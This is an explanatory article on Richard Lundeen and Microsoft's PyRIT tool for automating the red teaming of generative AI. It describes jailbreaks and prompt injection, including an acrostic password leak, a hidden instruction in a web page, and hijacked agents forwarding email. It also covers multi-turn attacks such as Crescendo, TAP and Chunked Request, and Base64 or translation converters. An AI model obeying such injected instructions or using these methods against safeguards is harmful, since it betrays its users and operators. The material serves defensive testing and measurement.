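# Richard Lundeen on automating the red teaming of generative AI

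## Richard Lundeen's work and what AI red teaming is

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by acting as an adversary, or as an ordinary user who runs into a failure, to find harmful behaviour before others do. Richard Lundeen, who signs blog posts as Rich, is an engineer on the Microsoft AI Red Team, which tests the company's AI models and products. Lundeen is one of the main developers of PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), an open-source framework that automates much of this testing.

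Most of the team's publications on automation list either many authors or only Microsoft. Lundeen's own signed writing consists of three short blog posts. Readers who want to distinguish Lundeen's views from Microsoft's therefore have to keep track of who signed each piece.

### From security testing to AI

*Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025), a review of research, traces the term "red team" to the map symbols of NATO and the US armed forces, which show hostile units in red. Computer security later borrowed the term. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a red team as "a group of people authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". "Authorized" means that the system's owner has agreed to the attack, and the owner gets a report afterwards on what worked. It is usually clear whether the attack succeeded, because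 the testers either reached their target, such as a payroll database, or did not.

Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound in response to a prompt, made this less clear. A chatbot that confidently gives a user the wrong dose of a medicine has done harm even though nobody broke into anything. Official definitions expanded to include such cases. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, listed "harmful or discriminatory outputs from an AI system" among the flaws that red teams look for, along with unforeseen behaviour and the potential for misuse. OpenAI quotes the passage in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

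The wider definition covers both safety and security risks. A safety risk is that a system produces harmful content or treats people badly, as in the example of the wrong dose. Microsoft's texts often call this a responsible AI risk. A security risk is that someone uses a system to reach data, run code or take actions without permission, as in the example of the payroll database.

People in the field disagree about how much of cybersecurity red teaming carries over to AI. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) presents AI red teaming as a "domain-specific evolution" of the cybersecurity kind, while Microsoft's team has stressed how different the work turned out to be. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red teaming, and some researchers worry that it can be more of a performance than a real reduction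 of risk. The paper also points out that most testing happens only in English, and that most company employees who do it know little about linguistics, law, history or ethics.

"AI red teaming" can also mean using AI to attack ordinary computer systems, which is the main subject of the 2025 review. PyRIT combines elements of both, since it can use one language model to attack another, but its purpose is to test AI.

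### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The security company Lakera built a game called Gandalf around this idea, and Microsoft used it as one of PyRIT's first demonstrations. In the game, a chatbot is told to keep a password secret, and the player tries to get the chatbot to reveal it. Asking directly soon stops working, so a player might instead request a poem in which the first letters of the lines spell the password. If the chatbot writes the poem, it reveals the password without writing it as a word.

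A prompt injection is an instruction placed in a model's input, often inside a document it reads, that makes it act against its user's or developer's wishes. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page with a recipe for lentil soup. The page's author has hidden an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reader to answer in rhyme. The user gets a rhyming summary and doesn't know why. The model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of text, and it has no certain way to tell which parts are instructions it should follow. The rhyme is harmless, but if the assistant can also read and send the user's email, the page's author could hide an instruction to forward some of it.

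The person typing is the attacker in Gandalf but the victim in the soup example, where the attacker may have written the page months earlier.

### Where PyRIT came from

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. In its post *3 takeaways* (January 2025), the company describes the team as one of the first in the industry to cover both security and responsible AI. Its staff include security specialists, experts in attacks on machine learning, and people who work on responsible AI. Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, discussed its work in September 2025 on the Talk Python podcast episode *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*. According to the show's notes, the team's remit now ranges from classic security to chemical and biological dangers and the autonomy of AI systems.

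In 2021, before PyRIT, Microsoft released Counterfit, a tool for automating attacks on classical machine learning systems, which sort or predict rather than write. The team began to red team generative systems in 2022 and found that Counterfit no longer met its needs, because both the principles and the possible points of attack had changed. It wrote one-off scripts instead, which grew into PyRIT as the team added features for new products and risks. Microsoft gives this account in *Announcing Microsoft's open automation framework to red team generative AI Systems*, the post that made PyRIT public on 22 February 2024. The post names Gary Lopez as the project's creator and acknowledges earlier work by others, including PAIR, an academic method for automating jailbreaks, and garak, an open-source project.

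By 1 July 2024, some 1,500 users of the code-hosting site GitHub had already starred the tool, according to the team's own paper, *PyRIT* (2024). The consultancy Rubinlake, in *PyRIT Assess*, reports about 4,500 stars in autumn 2026 and around 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to 30 September. These figures are a poor guide to how many organisations test with the tool, since a star is little more than a bookmark and automated build systems account for many downloads of any Python package. Version 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page, now at version 1.2.1, offers a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a framework for programmers, and still lists "human-led testing" alongside automated testing.

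### Lundeen's part in it

The 2024 announcement credits Lundeen under the heading "Engineering", ahead of Roman Lutz, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda and Amanda Minnich, but gives none of them a job title. The code is more informative about Lundeen's work. Lundeen's GitHub account is rlundeen2. PyRIT's release notes credit that account with the March 2025 blog post that Lundeen signed, and earlier notes credit it with the December 2024 post.

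Ecosyste.ms' *pyrit* page, which tallies activity in the project, attributed 164 of the project's 608 commits (saved changes to the code), or 27 per cent, to rlundeen2 in 2025. Lutz ranked second among the 75 contributors, with 100. Lundeen also led in pull requests (proposals to add changes to the project), with 256 of 1,193 to Lutz's 164.

These counts show sustained, central work on the code, but they are a poor guide to whose idea the project was. Lopez created it, yet an account named Gary, presumably his, has seven commits in the same table. Much of the thinking happened before there was any public code, and a commit can be anything from a corrected heading to a redesign of the whole system.

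A Rich Lundeen, very probably the same person, spoke in December 2011 at the 28th Chaos Communication Congress, a large annual gathering of hackers in Germany. According to the speaker page, he was a security engineer at Microsoft who worked on security research, penetration testing, code review and tool development. He had been a consultant at the security firm IOActive and held a master's degree in computer science from the University of Idaho. The name, employer and line of work match, but no public profile explicitly links the 2011 speaker to PyRIT.

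In their talk *New Ways I'm Going to Hack Your Web App* (2011), Lundeen and Jesse Ou looked at products such as Facebook, WordPress and Office 365, which had decent defences against standard attacks, and searched for edge cases those defences missed. They covered cross-site scripting, in which text that an attacker plants on a website runs as code in another visitor's browser. Prompt injection is similar, because in both cases a system treats text as instructions when it should only have displayed or read it. According to the abstract, the talk would also include advice on defending against everything shown.

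### Who signed what

Lundeen was the sole author of three of the five posts on PyRIT's blog as of 3 March 2025. The earliest (Lundeen, 2024), published on 3 December 2024, describes a common structure for multi-turn attacks, which use several messages, each chosen based on earlier replies from the target (the model or application under test). *Using PyRIT as a Bug Hunter* (Lundeen, 2025), published on 14 January 2025, is a short notice about a talk. *A More Generalized OpenAIChatTarget* (Lundeen, 2025), published on 3 March 2025, is the longest of the three and is about making PyRIT work with models from more suppliers.

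All three are engineering posts about parameters, naming, authentication and what broke when DeepSeek's model came out. None makes a case for automating red teaming, so Lundeen's views on that question have to be inferred from texts with other names on them or from the design of the code.

The talk, in early December 2024, covered Zero Day Quest, a Microsoft programme that rewards outside researchers for finding flaws, and how those researchers might use PyRIT. In the January notice, Lundeen names the other two speakers only as "Martin" and "Ram". They are probably Martin Pouliot and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, since both are listed as contributors in Microsoft's 2024 announcement and as authors on the PyRIT paper.

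Lundeen is also a co-author of two papers on AI red teaming. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) published the one on PyRIT in the proceedings of CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning for information security held in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. Its lead author is the Gary Lopez named in the announcement, and Lundeen is fourth of twenty authors. The other, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), came out in January 2025 and draws on the team's work across Microsoft. Blake Bullwinkel is its lead author, and PyRIT's *Bibliography* lists Lundeen nineteenth. Because authors share responsibility for what a paper claims, it is fair to attribute the views in both papers to Lundeen and co-authors, but attributing any particular sentence to Lundeen would be a guess.

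The February 2024 announcement is even further removed from Lundeen. It lists him as a contributor to the software, but it is written as "we" throughout and its claims are Microsoft's. It also advertised a webinar with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, without naming the speakers.

There is no known talk or signed post by Lundeen after March 2025. Colleagues have done the public speaking since. Lutz joined Westerhoff on the Talk Python podcast and presented PyRIT at the PyData conference in Seattle in November 2025 (Lutz, 2025). Jagdagdorj discussed similar topics in *AI Red Teaming and Automation* for USENIX, a computing research association. The team also issued a white paper in 2025 on how AI agents fail. The PyRIT bibliography names only the paper's first nineteen authors, and Lundeen is not among them. Microsoft now also refers readers to a newer paper, *PyRIT: Democratizing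 AI Red Teaming Through Open-Source Tooling*, which its PyRIT page cites without authors.

### Three ideas behind the work

Three ideas recur in the team's texts. Microsoft had stated all three by the time it released PyRIT, before Lundeen was named as an author of anything on the subject.

Automation should help human testers, not replace them. The software does the tedious work and flags likely problems, while a person decides on the strategy and examines the findings closely.

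Testers should look for safety risks and security risks together, because a single generative system can fail in both ways.

A generative AI system can answer the same input differently each time, so testers need to repeat their attempts before drawing conclusions.

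## Why generative systems are hard to test

When Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024, it gave three reasons why generative systems needed a new tool. Testers had to look for safety and security risks together, outputs varied, and the systems came in many forms, from standalone chatbots to features inside existing products, handling text, audio, images and video. Later that year, Lundeen and co-authors wrote in the paper *PyRIT* that traditional methods were "insufficient for the probabilistic nature and diverse architectures" of these systems.

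Together, these differences multiply the work. In Microsoft's example, a tester looking for violent content in a browser chat window has to try several strategies, several times each, to learn about one risk in one window. As a hypothetical illustration, if a product has 10 kinds of risk, 3 types of input and 20 plausible strategies, trying each combination 10 times takes 6,000 attempts. At two minutes each, one person would need five working weeks.

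The variety of generative systems also affects which attacks work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes a model that accepted both text and images. It usually refused to help with illegal activities when testers asked in text, but often complied when they overlaid the instructions on an image, so a text-only test would have missed the weakness. An encoded instruction that works on a large model may fail on a small one that can't decode it, so trying it there can waste effort. PyRIT handles this variety with interchangeable components.

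### Why outputs vary

A language model generates text by calculating a probability for each possible next fragment and then, usually, drawing one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a fragment other than the most likely one. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely fragment, but when two are almost equally likely, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change which one it picks and therefore the rest of the reply.

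Microsoft also pointed to the software around the model as a source of variation. An application has its own logic and may call different plugins from one request to the next. Small changes in the wording of a request can change the output. A supplier can replace the model behind a product, leaving testers with results for a system that no longer exists.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary by sending 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, 5 to 12 per cent did, partly because the labelling was inconsistent.

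The models' replies varied most on requests where people might disagree about what counts as harm. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. Of the 112 copyright-related requests, 89 per cent were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larger models may behave differently, but the result suggests that testers should use most of their repeats on borderline requests.

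### What a failed attack proves

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Testers can also use the formula to set an upper limit on p when n attempts have all failed. The usual limit, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of p at which n straight failures would happen only 5 per cent of the time.

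| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if p = 2% | Highest p still plausible after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 95% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 100 | 87% | 3% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.3% |

One failed attempt rules out very little, because even an attack that works 90% of the time has a 10% chance of failing on its first try. A hundred failures are much better evidence, but they don't rule out an attack that works about 3% of the time.

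Repeated attempts can also make an attack look more effective than it is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published comparison that reported success on 89 per cent of harmful requests for one jailbreak method and 31 per cent for another. The first method had 392 replies per request to choose from, while the second had one. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

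The researchers, who work at Microsoft, then tested repetition alone by sending 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. That was close to the 88 per cent scored by the best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model, though that study judged replies slightly differently.

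### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula applies to a single attack with a fixed probability, which is rare in real tests. In January 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80 per cent.

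If every attack had the same 57 per cent chance of working, 25 independent attempts would have raised the success rate to almost 100 per cent. It probably stopped at 80 per cent because some attacks hardly ever work, however often someone repeats them. Using an average in the formula therefore overstates the effect of repetition.

Figures for a later model have the same pattern. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on one attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

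Attackers also learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent. When NIST and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks specifically for an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 11 per cent for the strongest existing attack to 81 per cent for the strongest new one. From a hundred failures, a tester can estimate the highest success rate one attack is likely to have, but not how well a new attack would work. On the other hand, an attacker may never get a hundred attempts if the service suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests.

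A public competition gave attackers much more opportunity to adapt. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others.

A success rate also depends on which prompts the testers chose, so it doesn't measure the chance of harm in normal use. Lundeen and co-authors note in *PyRIT* that the percentages from their tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models are inflated because the team wrote the prompts to draw out harmful replies. Estimating the risk to ordinary users would require a sample of ordinary conversations.

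Some test prompts aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts that another study had used to test for banned political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Errors in judging replies can also distort the results. In their worked example, two systems each fail half the time, and a judge is right about 80 per cent of each system's replies. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each, one system appears to fail 60 per cent of the time and the other 46 per cent.

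### Two kinds of risk in one system

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Lundeen and co-authors distinguish the two kinds of risk mainly by their outcome. They also count attacks on the model itself, such as prompt injections, as security risks.

One of their cases was a conventional security flaw. An application that used generative AI to process video relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling program. An attacker could upload a specially made file to make the server send requests to internal addresses that outsiders can't reach (server-side request forgery), and possibly gain further privileges. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. The AI model played no part in the flaw, so a team that tested only the model would have missed it.

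In another case, testers posed as chatbot users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who spoke of self-harm. The testers had to judge whether a reply might hurt a vulnerable person, since there was no break-in to detect. The team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such judgements, but had not finished them when the paper came out.

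The team also tested an image generator for gender bias. It wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their genders, sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. A single picture of a female secretary with a male boss can't establish bias, which would appear in the proportions across many images. Even 50 images give only a rough estimate. If a generator made half its secretaries women, a batch of 50 would usually contain between 18 and 32 women.

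Lundeen and co-authors conclude from their work that testers can usually reproduce a traditional security flaw, explain it and rate its severity. When a prompt produces a reply that seems harmful, however, testers may not know what caused it or how often the prompt would do so again, and people may disagree about whether the reply is harmful. They also argue that harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it, and say that most safety research assumes an attacker.

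### One fault, both kinds of risk

These cases could equally support having two separate teams. The argument for joint testing is stronger for agents that read untrusted documents.

An agent that reads a stranger's email may follow an instruction hidden in it, as the assistant did with the lentil soup recipe. This fault is a security risk if the instruction is to forward the user's files, and a safety risk if it is to give the user dangerous medical advice.

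A single failure can be both a security problem and a content problem. In one of NIST's test tasks, a hidden instruction told the agent to email everyone the user was due to meet, with a link, supposedly to meeting notes, that an attacker could control. An agent that obeys misuses the user's account and writes deceptive messages to other people. A tester might miss this by reading only the agent's replies to its user, which might not show the emails, or by checking only permissions, because the user had allowed the agent to send email.

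Attackers can also combine weaknesses in the model with weaknesses in the software around it. In one operation that Lundeen and co-authors describe, the team used prompt injections in a less widely used language to find the names of internal functions. It then used another injection to make the system write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

### Objections to joint testing

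One objection is that safety and security need different methods. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, compare them to two ways of protecting a message. A checksum, a short number calculated from the message, reveals accidental damage in transit. It doesn't reliably reveal deliberate tampering, because whoever alters the message can also calculate a new checksum. Detecting that requires a code that depends on a secret key.

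Lin and colleagues define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as resisting deliberate attack. By these definitions, a jailbreak that produces hate speech is a security failure, whereas Microsoft's team would classify the resulting content as a safety harm. Two organisations could therefore report the same test under different headings. Lin and colleagues still favour considering safety and security together, because each kind of failure can cause the other.

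*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects to using security methods to measure harm. Threat modelling, in which security teams work out who might attack a system and how, aims to protect the system from the outside world, so it is poorly suited to measuring the harm the system does to people. The paper would keep threat modelling as one part of a broader safety assessment. The objection is a good reason not to grade the chatbot's replies to distressed users on a scale designed for software flaws, but it does not weaken the case for testing both risks.

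It is also unclear whether "red teaming" has a definite enough meaning to apply to both. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, studied six exercises at AI companies and a hacker conference, and surveyed 104 research papers. They too found no consensus on what the term covers. All six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. They warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

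Feffer and colleagues also separated risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, from those they considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. This division only roughly matches the one between safety and security. Their survey suggests that researchers rarely studied both kinds of risk together. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt with disputed risks, 19 with undisputed ones and 14 with both.

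Microsoft puts the different kinds of expertise in one team. The abstract of *How Microsoft Blends Safety and Security in AI Red Teaming*, a talk by Tori Westerhoff, describes a cross-functional group that combines security testing, attacks on machine learning and safety methods, and adjusts the mix to each product. Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, describes a later External Red Team Alliance that brings in universities, researchers and regional experts. Both are Microsoft's own accounts, and neither compares joint teams with separate ones.

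*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a paper by outside researchers, also calls for AI and cybersecurity red teams to merge, because attackers target the weakest part of a system whether or not it involves AI. It draws on a review of 69 cybersecurity papers, none of which reported exploiting an AI component, and 99 AI papers, none of which reported exploiting a conventional software flaw. The paper recommends bringing in psychologists or virologists when the risks call for them. It also acknowledges the opposing view that cybersecurity could impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

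*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticises current practice for concentrating on technical flaws in models, and argues that testers should account for the different requirements of safety, security and privacy. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still cites findings that the field is fragmented and lacks standard methods.

A joint test can report its results separately. NIST recommends looking at results task by task, because its 57 per cent average covered everything from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives another reason to keep results separate. The model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reported, but when tested as an agent without Anthropic's production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any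 other model in the comparison.

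## How PyRIT automates an attack

A person attacking a chatbot by hand writes a message, reads the reply and decides what to try next. PyRIT automates this cycle. When Microsoft released the tool in February 2024, it described a loop with three parts: an agent that sends prompts, the target, and a scoring engine that evaluates the replies. Current versions have more parts, but the loop is much the same.

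### One attack, step by step

Suppose a garden shop has a chatbot on its website. The shop's instructions to the chatbot contain a staff code word, MARIGOLD, and an order never to tell it to customers. A tester wants to know whether a customer could get the chatbot to reveal the word.

The tester first writes the objective in plain language, which here is to get the chatbot to reveal the staff code word. The tester also connects PyRIT to the target, the chatbot. If the shop has no direct connection for other programs, PyRIT can use the shop's website through an automated browser. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page lists this as one of several ways to reach whole applications.

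A second language model, the attacker, then writes the first message, which might ask whether staff get a discount. Microsoft's user guide, *Attack Configuration*, calls this model the "adversarial target" and the chatbot the "objective target". The terms are easy to confuse, and the guide calls the distinction "the single most useful piece of vocabulary here". Microsoft recommends an attacker model without content filters because a filtered one may refuse to write attacks.

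A converter may change the message before it goes out. One converter might translate it into Welsh, and another might encode it in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Converters can also work on replies, so one could translate the chatbot's Welsh answer back into English. PyRIT keeps both the original and the converted text, which lets the tester check later what the chatbot received.

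The chatbot might reply that staff do get a discount but that it can't discuss the details. A scorer then judges the reply. The scorer is often another language model that answers a true-or-false question, here whether the reply reveals the code word. The question should include the real code word, MARIGOLD, because a chatbot under pressure may invent one, and a scorer that doesn't know the real one could count that as a success.

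PyRIT stores the messages and the score in its memory, a database that the tester can search afterwards. Labels such as the operation's or operator's name make a run easier to find.

If the scorer returns false, PyRIT passes the result back to the attacker model, which writes another message, perhaps posing as a new employee this time. The loop ends when the scorer returns true or the attack reaches its turn limit. Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.RedTeamingAttack*, the technical reference for the basic multi-turn attack, lists a default limit of 10 turns. If the tester has set no scorer, PyRIT marks the outcome "undetermined".

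Whether PyRIT detects a successful attack can depend on the scorer. If the attacker model asks for the code word one letter at a time and the chatbot provides each letter, no single reply contains the word, so a scorer that reads only the latest reply could miss a complete leak. PyRIT's release notes for the first test version of 0.10.0 list a scorer for such cases, LookBackScorer, which reads the entire conversation.

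Each turn takes at least three model calls, one each for the attacker, the target and the scorer. A ten-turn attack therefore needs about 30 calls. The target's answers vary, so a tester might repeat the attack 100 times, which would take about 3,000 calls. One model can fill more than one role. In a code sample in Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks*, the target model also scores its own replies.

That guide includes the output of a run that failed at its limit of two turns. The attacker model was trying to get instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. Its first prompt hinted at this so vaguely that the target replied with a drink recipe. It then asked outright, and the target refused. The failure is very weak evidence that the target is safe, because the attacker model wasted one of its two turns. Microsoft set the limits low so that the examples would run quickly, and this run took 16 seconds.

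### Making the attacks interchangeable

Researchers have published several methods for choosing the attacker model's next message within this loop. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. If the target refuses, the attack backtracks and tries another approach. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) branches into several lines of attack and drops the weak ones. PAIR, the academic method that Microsoft credited in 2024, has an attacker model refine its prompt after each reply.

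Different contributors had built these methods into PyRIT in different ways. In the post of 3 December 2024, Lundeen described the resulting "weirdness" in version 0.4.0, released that August. All of the attacks needed an attacker model, a target and a scorer, but users had to set up each attack differently. The turn limit was `max_conversation_depth` in PAIR, set when the user created the attack, and `max_rounds` in Crescendo, set when the user ran it. The basic red teaming attack had an `attack_strategy` instead of an objective, and Lundeen asked in the post what that was. Crescendo returned a score when it finished, while the others mostly returned a conversation.

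A tester who wanted to try Crescendo after PAIR therefore had to rewrite both the setup and the code that read the results. PyRIT's developers also had to write nearly the same function several times. For instance, each attack had its own code for printing a conversation.

The solution was a shared interface, a set of names and behaviours that every multi-turn attack has to follow. The four existing attacks became versions of one general component, called the `MultiTurnOrchestrator` at the time. Four settings control most of its behaviour.

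| Setting | What it does | In the garden shop test |
|---|---|---|
| `objective_target` | Identifies the system under attack | The shop's chatbot |
| `adversarial_chat` | Supplies the model that writes the attacks | An unfiltered language model |
| `objective_scorer` | Judges whether the attack achieved its objective | A model that checks replies for MARIGOLD |
| `max_turns` | Limits the length of the conversation | 10 |

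The tester supplies the objective when running the attack, and can run several objectives in parallel. Every attack now returns the same kind of result, which includes the conversation and its outcome. "In most scenarios, you can substitute one orchestrator for another," Lundeen wrote. The attacks' features still differ, though, and the post mentions open requests to make them match.

Interchangeable parts save work mainly because they can be combined. For example, a team with 6 attacks, 10 converters and 5 targets can run all 300 combinations by writing 21 components instead of 300 separate programs. Adding another target takes one more component and allows 60 more combinations.

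By April 2026, PyRIT had more than 70 converters, 6 attack strategies and 53 sets of test prompts, according to *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship*, a post on a Microsoft blog (vsriramdas, 2026). Pairing each strategy with a single converter gives at least 420 ways to pursue one objective against one target. Many of these would waste money, so someone still has to choose which ones to run.

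Shared settings also make attacks easier to compare, because a tester can change the attack and keep the same target, scorer and turn limit. But using the same `max_turns` doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. TAP can try several messages where Crescendo sends one, so it may make far more attempts, and extra attempts alone can raise a success rate.

The parts can handle more than text. Microsoft explains that to test an image generator, a user makes the generator the target, tells the attacker model that it is writing image prompts, and chooses a scorer that can interpret pictures. The garden shop could use this to check whether its poster generator would paint MARIGOLD on a sign.

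A simple PyRIT attack applies a converter to a prompt and sends it once. A complex one may use half a dozen generative models to write and refine its messages, according to Lundeen and co-authors' 2024 paper on PyRIT. Some of PyRIT's current attacks send several messages without adapting to the replies. One of them, Chunked Request, splits a request across turns so that no single message looks unsafe.

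### When a compatible model isn't compatible

Lundeen's post of 3 March 2025 discusses how PyRIT connects to the target. Programs send requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), which sets the format of those requests. Many suppliers copy OpenAI's API so that software written for OpenAI's models also works with theirs. PyRIT's component for OpenAI's models, `OpenAIChatTarget`, should therefore have worked with all of these "OpenAI-compatible" models.

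When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the team wanted to test it with PyRIT. This didn't work at first, and Lundeen traced the problem to several small mismatches.

The first was authentication, the step in which a program proves it may use a service. Microsoft offered DeepSeek's model through Azure Foundry and OpenAI's models through Azure OpenAI. The two services required the access key under different headings in the request, and PyRIT often put it under the wrong heading. After the update, it sent the key under both.

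PyRIT also sent optional settings that Azure OpenAI accepted but DeepSeek's model on Azure Foundry didn't. One was `seed`, a setting meant to make a model's random choices repeatable. The team had run into this problem before, when a default limit on the length of replies stopped PyRIT from working with OpenAI's o1. The new version of PyRIT left out most optional settings unless the user asked for them.

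The third mismatch was in the message format. OpenAI's newer format labels each part of a message as text or image, and PyRIT used it for everything because all of OpenAI's models accepted it. When PyRIT used it with DeepSeek's model, Azure Foundry returned an error. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many suppliers' models, accepted the message, but the reply was "complete nonsense". PyRIT now uses the older, simpler format whenever a message is a single piece of text.

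A nonsense reply is more worrying than an error, because an error stops the test and the tester looks for the cause. A nonsense reply doesn't contain the code word, so a scorer would correctly return false and PyRIT would record a failed attack. After 100 such failures, a tester who trusted the usual calculation would conclude that the attack works at most 3 per cent of the time. That figure would be meaningless because the model had never received the messages in a form it could use.

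This conclusion follows from the case, though Lundeen doesn't draw it in the post, which is about compatibility. A simple precaution is to ask the target an ordinary question before attacking it. If the garden shop's chatbot can't give the shop's opening hours, its failure to reveal the code word isn't evidence that it resisted the attack.

The opposite mistake is to treat a working safeguard as a broken connection. When Azure OpenAI's content filter blocks a message, the service returns an error code. PyRIT recognised only the code 400 as a block, but some users began to get 500, which normally means that a server has failed. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyrit*, a copy of the project's release notes, version 0.8.0 recognised both codes and recorded the block properly. The notes credit Lundeen's account, rlundeen2, with a test for content filters in that release and with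 the main compatibility change in the previous one.

The March post also describes a new routine check that sends a prompt to each of 14 model connections, including DeepSeek, Groq and a model running on a local machine. Lundeen wrote that this would help the team avoid breaking "at least a good portion of models" with an update. Before that, the project's only tests of this kind were runs of its documentation examples.

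As part of the March solution, Lundeen had asked users to enter a model's full web address. But version 0.10.0 rebuilt the component on OpenAI's own software library, which takes a shorter base address, and stopped accepting the full address for Azure OpenAI. Maintaining a testing tool involves a lot of this work because suppliers keep changing the systems it connects to.

### Early uses

In the notice of 14 January 2025 about the Zero Day Quest talk, Lundeen writes that the three speakers introduced Microsoft's AI bug bounty and the kinds of bug it pays for, and went through one such bug in detail. They then gave an overview of PyRIT and demonstrated how it can find bugs of these kinds. Lundeen doesn't identify the bug there or say how long PyRIT took to find anything, so the notice documents a use of the tool but not how well it works.

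In the 2024 paper, Lundeen and co-authors reported that Microsoft's AI Red Team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations, including tests of the Copilot assistants and of the Phi-3 models before their release. They supported their description of the software with a proof-of-concept experiment and a case study from real work. Several generations of newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

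### From orchestrators to scenarios

PyRIT has changed a great deal since Lundeen's posts, and some of the changes continue work he described in them. In December 2024 he wrote that the team planned to standardise the single-message attack in the same way as the multi-turn ones. The notes for the first test version of 0.10.0 list the rework of single-turn objectives under rlundeen2, and the larger job of turning orchestrators into what are now called "attacks" under another contributor, bashirpartovi.

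Version 0.10.0 also separated objectives from prompts, which PyRIT had previously stored as the same kind of thing. For example, "Reveal the staff code word" is an objective, and a long story about a new employee who has forgotten the code word is one of many prompts that could serve it. According to PyRIT's release notes, this helps scorers because they can now judge a reply against the objective itself instead of having to infer the attacker's goal from a misleading story.

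The other major addition is the scanner, which runs prepared tests from a single command. Its first version, in 0.7.0, could send only single messages. Version 0.8.0 added most of the multi-turn attacks, though Ecosyste.ms' copy of the notes still labels the feature experimental. By 2026, Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* described it as "the primary way to run security assessments" with PyRIT.

The scanner runs scenarios, each of which combines attack strategies, test prompts and scoring for one kind of problem. The AI Red Team's own set covers harmful content, psychosocial harm, cyber misuse, jailbreaks, leaks and scams, which include both safety and security risks. For the garden shop, the leakage scenario would be the obvious place to start. The `pyrit_scan` command suits automatic runs, such as those after each change to a product, while `pyrit_shell` lets a tester adjust a scenario and compare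 results along the way.

Microsoft has also built PyRIT into a commercial service. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* announced a public preview of a tool in Azure AI Foundry that uses PyRIT to probe customers' models and applications. Teams that use the open-source version must assemble more themselves. vsriramdas describes PyRIT as supplying "the building blocks, not the pipeline", and explains how to add a step that can hold back a release when a scan finds too many problems.

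The project has since moved on GitHub from Microsoft's Azure organisation to its main one, at microsoft/PyRIT. Version 1.0.0 followed in July 2026. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT* entry, this version organised attack techniques, targets, converters and scorers into registries, where the software can look up each part by name. It also redesigned the memory and added techniques from garak, the separate open-source project that Microsoft had acknowledged in 2024.

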